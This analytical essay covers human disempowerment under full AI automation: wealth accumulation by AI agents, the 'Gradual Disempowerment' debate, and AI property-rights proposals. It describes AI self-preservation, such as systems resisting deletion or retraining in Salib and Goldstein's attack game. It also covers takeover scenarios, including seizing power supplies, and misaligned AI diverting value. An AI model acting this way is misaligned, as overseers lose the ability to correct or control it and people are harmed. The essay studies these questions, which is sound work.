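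This result no longer holds when some claims can't be traded. Over-optimistic investors may then push prices so high that accurate investors sensibly spend their money now instead of buying, save too little, and disappear from the market (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). The result also assumes an economy of limited size. If the economy can grow without limit, investors' survival in the market also depends on how they value extra spending as they get richer (Blume and Easley 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*).

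Mortality also limits how much wealth good forecasters accumulate. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models an economy in which people have finite lives and newcomers keep arriving. In the model, the best forecasters die before they gain much from their forecasts, and prices depend mostly on rich people who were right in the past.

AI agents don't have to die, so those that make better forecasts could wait for their advantage to build up. But they would be investing in a growing economy where nobody can buy a claim on most future inventions, so better forecasts alone would not guarantee that they ended up with the world's wealth.

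### Which owners would pull ahead?

Applying these ideas to full automation, Trammell and Patel predict that nearly everything would eventually belong to owners who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Investing talent would stop mattering, because anyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice.

Large fortunes could still earn higher returns than small ones, because some investments have fixed costs. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that larger endowments earned higher returns. The share of US corporate capital in private firms, which small investors can rarely buy into, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

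In a fully automated economy, a family that squandered its fortune could almost never recover, so Trammell and Patel expect more owners to use trusts that stop their heirs from spending the capital. They also expect foundations to receive a growing share of income. The American rule that foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year would hardly slow the growth of a foundation whose investments earned many times that. The share of wealth held by non-human owners could therefore grow even if no AI agent ever owned anything.

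*Dos Capital*, a January 2026 reply, objects that Trammell and Patel assume humans will remain the owners. If AI systems could own capital, it argues, the highest returns would go to systems instructed to seek them, and those systems would end up owning everything. Kulveit made a similar objection in a comment, predicting that the human share would fall to roughly zero.

The objection is good because AI agents could be more patient than any family and much better at keeping commitments. But software isn't inherently patient. An agent that served a person might save or spend whatever that person wanted. Agents would also start with very little, so it matters how long they would take to catch up.

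### How fast a 99% share could shrink

Let people own 99 units of wealth and AI agents 1, and let both earn the same return. The agents spend nothing, while people spend a fixed fraction of what they earn. If people's wealth grows at a yearly rate *h* and the agents' at a rate *a*, the two are equal after

*t* = ln 99 ÷ ln[(1 + *a*)/(1 + *h*)] years.

If the return is 10% a year and people spend a fifth of it, their wealth grows 8% a year while the agents' wealth grows 10%. The agents own as much as people after about 250 years. With a 50% return, the growth rates are 40% and 50%, and the agents catch up after about 67 years. The table also shows what happens if people spend more.

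| Return | Fraction of returns people spend | Years to parity | People's wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | a fifth | 250 | 230 million times as large |
| 50% | a fifth | 67 | 5 billion times as large |
| 10% | half | 99 | 120 times as large |
| 10% | all | 48 | unchanged |

In the first two rows, people become extremely rich long before they lose their majority of the world's wealth. Limits on land, energy or materials might stop growth much earlier. If growth in the first row ended once people were a million times richer, they would still own almost four fifths of the world's wealth. The third row is more worrying because people lose their majority after much less growth. Unequal returns would have the same effect as unequal spending. If people spent nothing but earned 8% while the agents earned 10%, it would again take 250 years for the two shares to become equal.

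The outcome is different if people spend a fixed amount. Suppose people start with 99 units of wealth and the agents with 1, everyone earns 10% a year, and people spend 1 unit a year. The returns on 10 of people's units pay for this spending forever. Their other 89 units grow at 10% a year, as fast as the agents' single unit, so people's share of wealth settles near 89/90, or about 98.9%.

People could spend 9 units a year, most of their initial income of 9.9, and their share would still settle at 90%. If they spent 10, they would lose everything after about 48 years.

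The long-run result therefore depends on whether people's spending keeps pace with their wealth. Spending might level off if people run out of things they want to buy. But if agents bid up the price of land and energy, people would have to spend more each year just to live as before. Even if people's total wealth grows, those who start with little could spend more than their returns and lose all they have.

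### Wages, copies and agents that own nothing

So far the agents have lived only on investments. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that AI systems must also be paid for the resources they use. Depending on the rules about property, they might save part of this pay and eventually control most capital.

Suppose people reinvest everything they earn, and their wealth grows by 10% a year. The agents do the same, but each year they also save wages equal to 1% of the world's total wealth, so total wealth grows by 11% a year. Even though people spend nothing, the agents' wealth equals theirs after about 75 years. If the agents began with no wealth, this would take only a year longer, because starting wealth makes little difference to a group with a steady income.

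The time to parity depends heavily on how much agents are paid. If competition kept their pay low, as Davidson expects, and they could save only a tenth as much, or 0.1% of total wealth a year, parity would take about 750 years.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) shows a similar drift in a simulated country that uses foreign companies' AI and pays them licence fees worth about an eighth of its output. The foreigners' share of the country's capital rises to about 70%, or approaches 100% if the fees grow as automation spreads. The foreign owners are not AI agents, but their share grows in much the same way, because they earn a steady income from outside their group and buy assets with it.

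Agents would not increase their total wealth just by copying themselves. If an agent with 1 unit of wealth makes 99 copies of itself and shares the money equally, each of the 100 has a hundredth of a unit. Copies would add to the total if each could earn and keep a wage, although more copies would also increase competition and lower pay.

Copying agents would matter most if a group's income depended on its size. Trammell and Patel argue that high birthrates would not win a group much of the world's wealth while income came from capital, but could if governments capped inequality. The same applies to copying agents. If 8 billion people and 80 billion agents received equal payments from a common fund, people would get one eleventh of the money. Alexander points out that any basic income would need a limit on how many children a person could have, since technology might allow millions. A basic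 income that included agents would need a similar limit on copies.

If AI agents could not own anything, their earnings would go to whoever owned them. People's share of wealth could still fall as companies and foundations accumulated property, but otherwise wealth would only move between humans. A thrifty group that started with 1% of the wealth could gain share just as the agents would have. If everyone earned 10% a year, and the group's members and heirs spent none of it while everyone else spent a fifth, the group would own half the world's wealth after 250 years.

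The owners of machines might also stop needing other people's savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that automation can undermine itself, because workers who lose income save less, which leaves less money for new machines. They define "breakaway" as the point when savings from the income of machines and AI can pay for all further automation. In their model, investors who plan ahead may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. After breakaway, workers could no longer slow automation by refusing to save.

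Even then, patient owners could take over the rest of the wealth only if other people were allowed to sell it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay from July 2026, makes this point about a scenario in which some people buy up other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass. It argues that letting people trade their claims to galaxies is a design choice. A claim that nobody could sell would protect careless owners and their children, but it would also stop them from exchanging it for something they needed more, or from moving their wealth when the economy changed.

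## Can people own resources and still lose control of them?

A ban on selling could keep all shares and land under human ownership forever, yet the owners might have no say in how their property was used. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest argument that this could happen to nearly everyone. Their critics mostly accept that people will hand over much of their work and decision-making to AI systems, but dispute whether people would lose control if those systems were loyal.

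### The six claims

The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment" rests on six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems needed people less, both kinds of influence would weaken.
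4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drifted away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Explicit influence includes voting, striking, boycotting a company and giving to a charity. Implicit influence doesn't require people to intend any influence. Someone in a rich city can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because someone values her work enough to pay her. None of them has to care whether she gets her coffee. Governments similarly need clerks and soldiers, who might refuse an order. In culture, ideologies that ruined their believers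 have tended to die out with them, but machines could keep spreading such ideologies.

Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit influence because they have never seen a society without it. History only partly supports this. Being needed helped English peasants after the Black Death, but it has given migrant workers in the Gulf almost no power.

### Why people would hand over decisions

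People can lose control of their resources without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to delegate to AI besides competition between firms. An employer who hires a person must follow rules on minimum pay, safety and social security, but few comparable rules apply to AI systems. A student who thinks machines will soon do all translation won't train as a translator, which leaves fewer translators and gives firms another reason to automate. Governments fear falling behind rival states, and may like AI officials that take no bribes and build no factions. In private life, an AI companion can offer more patience than most friends do.

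In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, elections continue and politicians still sign the laws, but they rely on AI systems to draft those laws and even to explain existing ones. The economy grows quickly, and more and more of its output goes into computing for purposes that no person chose. In absolute disempowerment, firms might also stop making things people need, because human customers have become too small a part of the market.

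EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that the paper gives no probability or timetable for this.

### When a remedy moves the problem

The economy, the state and culture can restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. Governments can regulate companies that misbehave, and journalists can expose governments that do. Tobacco companies, however, spent decades using their money to influence both legislation and public attitudes.

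They also argue that a remedy can overload the institution that provides it. Suppose machines take most jobs, and the government taxes the machines' owners to pay everyone an income. People keep their standard of living, but they now depend on government payments, and the government no longer needs taxes on their work. Their security depends almost entirely on elections and courts, which the government now has less reason to respect. If the government also tries to protect citizens from manipulative AI content, officials gain more control over what voters see.

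Tom Davidson, who also thinks AI advisers could keep human investors competitive, asked why the feedback would not work in people's favour. He argued that the three systems start out in fairly good condition, and that rich citizens with votes could pay for honest media and elect governments that protect them. The paper does not settle this question. Feedback amplifies a small change in either direction, so the argument still needs a reason to expect the first change to be bad. The strongest candidate is the loss of wages, which are most people's main source of economic power.

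### Does it take disloyal AI?

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument all involve one of two more familiar dangers. Either the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its users do not share, or a few humans take power from everyone else. He agrees that ordinary people could lose their wages and their hold over the state. But somebody would still own the companies and run the government. Those people would have money, formal authority and, if alignment had been solved, truthful AI assistants to tell them what was coming. He guesses that a world in which even they lose power, despite aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

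He also denies that handing over decisions is bad in itself. Human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI system might get people more of what they want than they would by deciding for themselves. Keeping humans in charge could then be like letting a ten-year-old make a family's big decisions.

As with the busy owner in Aghion and Tirole's model, a great deal then depends on whose aims the AI systems share.

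Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's two lead authors, answered that most AI systems will serve institutions, which is different from serving the people nominally in charge. For example, if AI systems working for the US government are loyal to it as an institution, the humans at the top may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the country is heading for dictatorship, and both citizens and officials would resist. In his view, even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their organisations more than they direct them.

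Davidson replied that leaders would foresee this and change the systems' goals. He added that a state's official aims include protecting its people, so an AI that pursued those aims faithfully ought to protect those people.

The second reply is weak, because organisations often do not pursue their official aims, as the East India Company's wars showed. The first is stronger, at least where one person has both the authority and a reason to change the instructions, but a company with a million small shareholders may have no such person.

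Another critic of the paper pointed out that shareholders already know very little about what their companies do, and the companies still mostly work for their benefit. This is good evidence that owners can give up control of daily business without losing the income from it. But auditors, judges, rival bidders and directors who fear prison protect shareholders. If AI systems took over those roles too, shareholders would have to trust those systems as much as they trust the companies.

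Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. To keep up, people must use AI systems that return less than 1% of the value they create and divert the rest to their own aims. People gradually adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, and companies stop selling AI that would tell them otherwise. The systems are misaligned, but they never plan to seize power. Davidson doubts that this situation would last, because people could put millions of AI researchers to work on alignment during the years it took to develop.

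He thinks society can wait for the same reason, since a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with better AI to help them. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) think people should prepare now. Waiting is reasonable only if people keep the means to respond, and the central risk the paper describes is that they would be losing those means while they waited.

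### Would AI advisers warn their owners?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the paper that people could ask an AI system where a new way of running a company or a government would lead before they adopted it. If the answer was that all humans would lose control, they would choose something else. Every shareholder and official who wanted to stay powerful would have a selfish reason to ask, so this would not require unusual wisdom or public spirit.

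Kulveit asked who would do the asking. He imagined a polite AI adviser that tells a citizen she is losing her influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. The adviser then declines to help her pursue that reform, because other AI systems loyal to the government are supervising it.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted that good advice would be enough. He gave the example of Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have consulted the best economists and been warned that price controls would harm the country, but either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes was undecided overall, because he also saw merit in Greenblatt's point that people do not want bad things to happen to them.

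One of the paper's co-authors argued that even perfectly loyal advisers might fail when a problem needs everyone to act together. He compared people to monkeys whose valuable forest lies beside a growing human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, who can see exactly what is happening. But humans who work for themselves earn more than the representatives, and companies and the government keep bidding for the land. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. He said he was not certain of this, and that it depended on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

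Greenblatt's objection works well against any story in which nobody notices the danger until too late, but less well if people notice and each of them would lose by acting alone. The monkeys, however, never had a vote, a police force or an army, and people start with all three. The comparison with them therefore doesn't explain how people would lose control of the state that protects their land, which is the step that most needs explaining.

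### Short-term bargains

David Krueger, another co-author, thinks competition would push even well-informed leaders into bad bargains. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI do as it pleased with everything he owned afterward. As more people made such deals, others would have to do the same, because if they fell behind, they would have nothing left to protect.

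Davidson objected that this story still involves misaligned AI, since with aligned AI the leader could leave his property to a system that kept pursuing his aims. Krueger disagreed. He expects safer AI systems will often perform worse, so people may choose unsafe ones even when they know how to build safe ones.

Much then depends on whether keeping humans in control sets a group back once or every year. Suppose two groups begin with equal power. Group A lets its AI systems do whatever makes the group most powerful, and its power grows by 10% a year. Group B insists that humans stay in charge.

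| Cost to group B | B's share of power after 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A single loss of 10% at the start | 47% | 47% |
| Growth of 9% a year instead of 10% | 39% | 1% |

Greenblatt expects the cost to be mostly one-time. Once group B has a loyal and capable AI system, the system can gather resources as fast as any rival and let humans decide later what to do with them.

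Greenblatt also worked through a case in which nobody has solved alignment yet. Two companies, A and B, are racing, and B's lead is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three months. If B spends a month on safety, it still wins the race in a third of cases. If that work succeeds half the time, B wins with its AI under control in one case out of six, compared with one in two if safety had required no extra work. These are bad odds, but Greenblatt would call the result a failure to align AI, and he doesn't think it needs a separate theory of gradual disempowerment.

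A yearly cost seems likely wherever humans have to check decisions one at a time, as in fast financial trading. It seems less likely where they can test a system thoroughly once and then rely on it. A government could make group A follow the same rules as group B, which would remove A's advantage. Between countries, this would take a treaty that lets each side check whether the other is complying.

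### The kings who kept their titles

Kulveit's favourite example is the British monarchy. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs duties for the king in the thirteenth century. Kings then had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money. Today the authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he decides neither the rates nor the spending. Human owners of an automated economy might likewise have a legal right to its income but no control over how it is used.

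A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side fought Charles I in a civil war and beheaded him in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave up what remained of their power with these examples in mind. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force while others surrendered, which is the sudden takeover that gradual disempowerment is supposed to be an alternative to.

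The objection is right about the seventeenth century, but British monarchs still had considerable power after 1688. They chose their ministers and could veto laws, but no monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's hereditary estates in return for a fixed £800,000 a year. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government, but the new prime minister could not win a majority in the House of Commons, and the old government returned within five months. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. Parliament controlled the money, and ministers knew how to run the government. The revolutions had established who would win a confrontation, and monarchs then lost their remaining power through routine steps, without a battle.

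The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, are a closer match for an owner who delegates too much. During the seventh century they left more and more of the government and the army to officials called mayors of the palace. Eventually the kings had little except the title. In 751 a mayor named Pepin, with the pope's approval, took the crown and sent the last Merovingian to a monastery.

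The Merovingians fell without a popular revolution, so their case supports Kulveit's point that delegation can make formal authority worthless. But the mayors were ambitious landowners who fought battles with one another for control of the kingdom. Their aims differed from the kings', which is what Davidson means by misalignment. The kings' experience therefore does not show what would happen to owners whose delegates had no ambitions of their own.

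### What people delegate now

Evidence from workplaces shows a lot of delegation but much less loss of control. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025.

Where companies used generative AI, workers did fewer tasks themselves and spent more time supervising. Some customer service staff monitored a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. Lawyers reviewed clauses that software had found or drafted. Armstrong and Shah found no significant layoffs linked to the technology and found that employees often had considerable freedom in how they used it.

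Some companies limited what AI could decide. One used a language model to summarise and sort customers' questions but didn't let it write the replies, because the company couldn't predict what it would say. An older kind of program sent the same answer to everyone who asked the same type of question.

AI agents came up only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah saw them as an incremental change from earlier office automation, and expected people to keep a critical role in most high-stakes tasks. That conclusion may not last, because the study covers established firms with large workforces, which tend to change slowly. Armstrong and Shah say the bigger changes might come from new competitors that organise work in a completely different way.

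A supervisor also needs to know enough to disagree with an AI. At one large drug company, AI helped to prepare documents for regulators. Experienced employees could check and correct the drafts, but a novice would not have known whether to trust them. If companies stop giving junior staff the routine work, they may later run out of people who can do the checking. The study notes that companies using AI tools have hired fewer junior software engineers, though it is not clear that the tools are the reason. EconoTimes reports that Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn in a position paper that people may pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval, and may lose the skills they need to supervise it. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

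Some control has moved to suppliers. Many companies in the MIT study first built their own AI tools and later bought tools from specialists. AI features also arrived in software that companies already used, without the companies or their workers choosing to adopt them.

In *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its AI model Claude to find out how often the model undermined people's judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. The paper reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Researchers can tell from a conversation log that someone relied heavily on advice, but not whether she would have made a better decision alone.

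### How to measure a loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the money these systems spend without supervision, and their share of the films, articles and songs that people consume. For governments, they suggest tracking how complex laws become and how much AI does in courts, policymaking and the security forces.

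Most of these figures would measure how much people delegate, which is not the same as losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can delegate a great deal and still keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A useful measure would test whether those protections work.

Suppose two managers each approve 98% of an agent's recommendations. The agent may be very good, or the managers may have stopped reading. To find out, their company could secretly add 50 bad recommendations to each manager's list. If one manager rejects 45 of them and the other rejects five, the first has much more actual control over the decisions. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

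A company could also switch an agent off for a week, or move to another supplier, and record the cost. If the business can't survive without the agent, the right to dismiss it is worth very little. For a government, researchers could check whether policy followed when voters changed their minds on an issue, and how long it took.

Such tests would be harder to interpret for a whole society. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, voters might get exactly the policies they asked for, but the systems would have influenced what they asked for. Davidson expected rich human consumers to keep culture serving their interests. Kulveit objected that economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But owners who compete for attention may not choose content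 that is good for the audience.

### Is a falling share a harm if everyone grows richer?

The British royal family has lost power but remained rich. People in an automated economy might likewise become far richer while their share of total wealth and their influence over decisions shrank. Whether this would harm them is as much a moral question as an economic one.

A falling share is often harmless. Britain produced about 9% of the world's output in 1870 and produces between 2% and 3% now, but the average Briton is many times richer. Other countries created most of the new wealth themselves, without Britons having to lose anything. If AI agents created new wealth in the same way, people would have little reason to complain merely about owning a smaller share of the total. And if the agents could themselves be well or badly off, wealth that benefited them would not be wasted.

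Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss, even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct the economy towards ends it had chosen. Davidson also worries that vast resources could go to things no human values. Because this kind of loss may not make any living person worse off, someone who cares only about the welfare of people alive today could dismiss it, while someone who thinks the long-run future matters could regard it as one of the worst things that might happen.

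The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom suggests a harm that does fall on individuals. He argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave lives at the master's mercy. Rich people with no control over their economy would be in a similar position, as many citizens of the Gulf monarchies are now. A critic who cares only about welfare could answer that dependence is bad only if the master might turn cruel. In practice, both views would often lead to the same conclusion, since people who could not defend their income would have no guarantee of keeping it.

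Both views also give a reason to care more about whether people can take back the power to make decisions than about how many decisions they hand over. A woman who hires a gardener and never looks at the flower beds again still controls her garden as long as she can dismiss him. People could likewise let AI systems make nearly every economic decision and still be free, if they could really change the arrangement later.

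Davidson's comparison with a ten-year-old is a serious challenge to giving people a right to overrule AI systems, because a child who could dismiss her parents might do so over something as minor as bedtime. If AI systems were that much wiser than people, overruling them could do great damage. But parents' authority ends when the child grows up, whereas a permanent transfer of control to AI systems would bind even people not yet born, who never agreed to it.

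## Would property rights for AI agents make human property safer?

People who let AI systems make nearly every economic decision would need some reason to expect those systems to leave human property alone. Loyalty would be one reason, but some AI agents may have aims of their own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose to make even those agents respect human owners by letting the agents own property too.

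### What an AI agent can own today

AI agents cannot currently own anything. Under the law as Salib and Goldstein describe it, AI systems are the property of whoever creates them and have neither rights nor duties. The owner may copy, change or delete a system at will and keeps whatever it earns.

Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying legal personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment, and North Dakota and Utah passed similar laws in the next two years. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property, serving as company officers or marrying. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", but the European Union never created that status.

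An AI agent can still control property that someone else legally owns. Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human, but the rules for limited liability companies are looser. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that a person could set up such a company, bind it by contract to do whatever software decides, and then leave it with no human members. Courts might not accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a few months.

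A trust is another possibility. The trustee, a person or a company, would hold the title, and the trust's terms could require the trustee to follow an agent's instructions. The agent could not be the trustee, and it could not go to court if the trustee ignored it.

An AI agent can control cryptocurrency without a trustee, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can move the money, and software can hold a key. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Legally, the money could belong only to a person or company behind the chatbot, and an agent could not sue a thief who emptied its wallet.

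All three workarounds let an agent control property it does not legally own, the reverse of the British monarchy's position. The agent keeps that control only until the legal owner or a court intervenes.

### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein think the present law makes conflict more likely. Suppose a company owns a capable AI system whose goals overlap with its own by 40%, and it could have one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company will want to delete or retrain the first system. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Because police and governments would support the company, the system also has reason to disable them.

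They model this as a game between two players, humans and AI systems. To "attack" means to try to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the systems down or retraining them. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

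If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Threatening to punish the AI systems would not help. A system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

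A law against deleting AI systems would be fragile, though it seems more promising. Suppose humans may still make the systems work for them, and the law forces humans to give up part of the 5,000 they would get from a one-sided attack. The systems will obey only if they receive more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans will keep the law only if they retain more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. Both conditions can hold only if the amount to be divided is above 4,000. With 5,000, for example, the law could give the systems 1,500 and leave humans 3,500. But since every protection takes something from humans, the systems would have reason to doubt that the law would last.

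### How trade changes the game

A contract can leave both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, whose money is worth 1 to him in other uses. If they trade at a fair price, each ends up with 3 instead of 1. Without a court, the buyer would do best to take the goods and not pay, so the seller would not deliver. Because a court would make him pay, the trade goes ahead.

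Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. But they could sign many small contracts. For example, an agent might invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. The agent would need a right to own the computing power, or the agent's owner could take it back, and a right to sue anyone who damaged it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems all three rights, to make contracts, own property and sue.

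Unlike an attack, trade can be repeated. At 3 per trade, each side has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than it could have won with a successful surprise attack.

This calculation treats a distant gain as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that impatience would only raise the number of trades needed, but if the two sides are impatient enough, no number of trades will do. If each side values next year's gains 5% less than this year's, one trade a day forever is worth about 22,000 today, more than the 5,000 from attacking. One trade a week is worth only about 3,100, so attacking would be the better choice. The argument therefore holds only if trade between humans and AI systems is large compared with what either could seize.

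Peace is also only one of two stable outcomes in the new game. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and think granting rights would help by showing AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

Proponents of property rights for AI agents cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but Germany and Britain were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All these groups also had something to sell each other, and humans might not always have something to sell to AI agents.

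### If human work loses its value

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. AI systems might still buy land or minerals from them, but only until the systems had bought everything they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human labour.

Like Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein think human labour could keep its value long after AI systems had become better at every task, because computing power might be too valuable to spend on work that people can do. This works only if an AI system is short of something people don't need. People can live without computer chips, so a system short of chips gains by hiring people. But people need energy to live, so a system short of energy would use up what it lacks by employing them. Salib and Goldstein write that its best course would then be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

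Comparative advantage does not guarantee people a wage they could live on, and a lower wage would not protect them either. Peace could even break down before human work lost its value, because peace in the repeated game depends on both sides expecting that trade might always continue. If AI systems could foresee the date of the last worthwhile trade, they would plan to attack then. Humans would therefore have reason to attack first, and the same reasoning would move the conflict earlier still.

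### Property as a convention

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that human property could be safe even if nobody wanted human labour. Assadi thinks property is secure because each owner expects the others to respect it and fears what would happen if they stopped. If AI agents owned property under the same law as people, an agent that helped to rob humans would weaken the rule that protected its own wealth. People could then live entirely on income from their property.

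The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared a future full of highly capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell. She needs the locals to obey a law that protects her savings, but she does not need them to share her values. She is safest if they use the same law to keep peace among themselves.

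In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that productive agents might not care what happened to unproductive people. They could respect only the property of useful agents, take everything from humans and keep trading with one another. Assadi answered that today's useful agents will become obsolete once better ones exist, and will then have to live on their savings, so they would not want to have set a precedent for robbing owners who no longer work.

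The most advanced agents might not expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still have to worry about weaker agents, who might see that they would lose their property next and refuse to work for the same pay. Filan replied that the strongest agents could seize the weaker ones' computers to run copies of themselves, whereas a human conqueror can't turn captured land into copies of himself. Assadi answered that the weaker agents could threaten to destroy the computers, and that small, cheap systems may always be better for simple jobs.

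### When other owners were robbed

Assadi supports his argument with cases from human history and an imaginary case in which the other 49 states seize Alaska's property. Excluding federal property, it is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other states could amend the Constitution to take it and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. But Americans also have relatives in Alaska, see Alaskans as people like themselves, and are used to obeying the law. The example can't show which of these reasons matters most, and Assadi doesn't offer it as evidence.

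Assadi's main real example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, banned private trade and took grain from the peasants. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the attack on property did not cause all of the decline. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who were doing the work. A peasant who expects to lose his grain has good reason to grow less, but an AI agent would have no such reason to produce less if it was confident that only humans would lose their property.

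Governments have seized the property of one class of owners without frightening the rest. Henry VIII took the land of every English monastery, and the people who bought it defended the change. After the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. The tenants became owners, and decades of rapid growth followed. Those landlords were rentiers, as people would be in Assadi's future, and taking their land did not make anyone else's property less secure.

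The removal of the Cherokees is another difficult case for him, because they had gone a long way towards joining the American legal system and still lost their land. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which needed much less land than hunting, and to give up the rest of their land. The Cherokees took up farming and adopted a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court upheld their rights against the state of Georgia. In 1838 the army forced most of them west anyway, and thousands died.

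Assadi blames removal on Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and argues that it was bad for the United States because tribes further west learned not to trust the government. Removal may have been bad for the country as a whole, but the settlers in Georgia got the land, and other people fought most of the later wars. Fear of the consequences of breaking a convention protects property only if the people who would gain from breaking it also expect to suffer those consequences.

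Even Jefferson's policy would have taken most of the tribes' land. Assadi guessed on AXRP that the tribes would have needed to keep only about a tenth of it. He described the transfer of the rest as a partly forced sale, which he considered economically rational though not necessarily just. AI agents could reason the same way, leaving people enough to live on and buying the rest on terms people couldn't refuse, without ever openly breaking the law.

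Assadi accepts that the colonisation of Tasmania came close to a rational total expropriation. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and its people had much simpler technology than the British settlers who arrived around 1800. The settlers killed most of them, and the authorities moved the survivors to a smaller island, where many more died. Assadi calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, although thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians alive today trace their descent from them. He argues that people and AI agents would be in a different position because they would already share a legal system, and because the settlers found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The second point is doubtful, since a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with the surviving bands in the early 1830s and persuaded them to leave with promises that the government did not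 keep.

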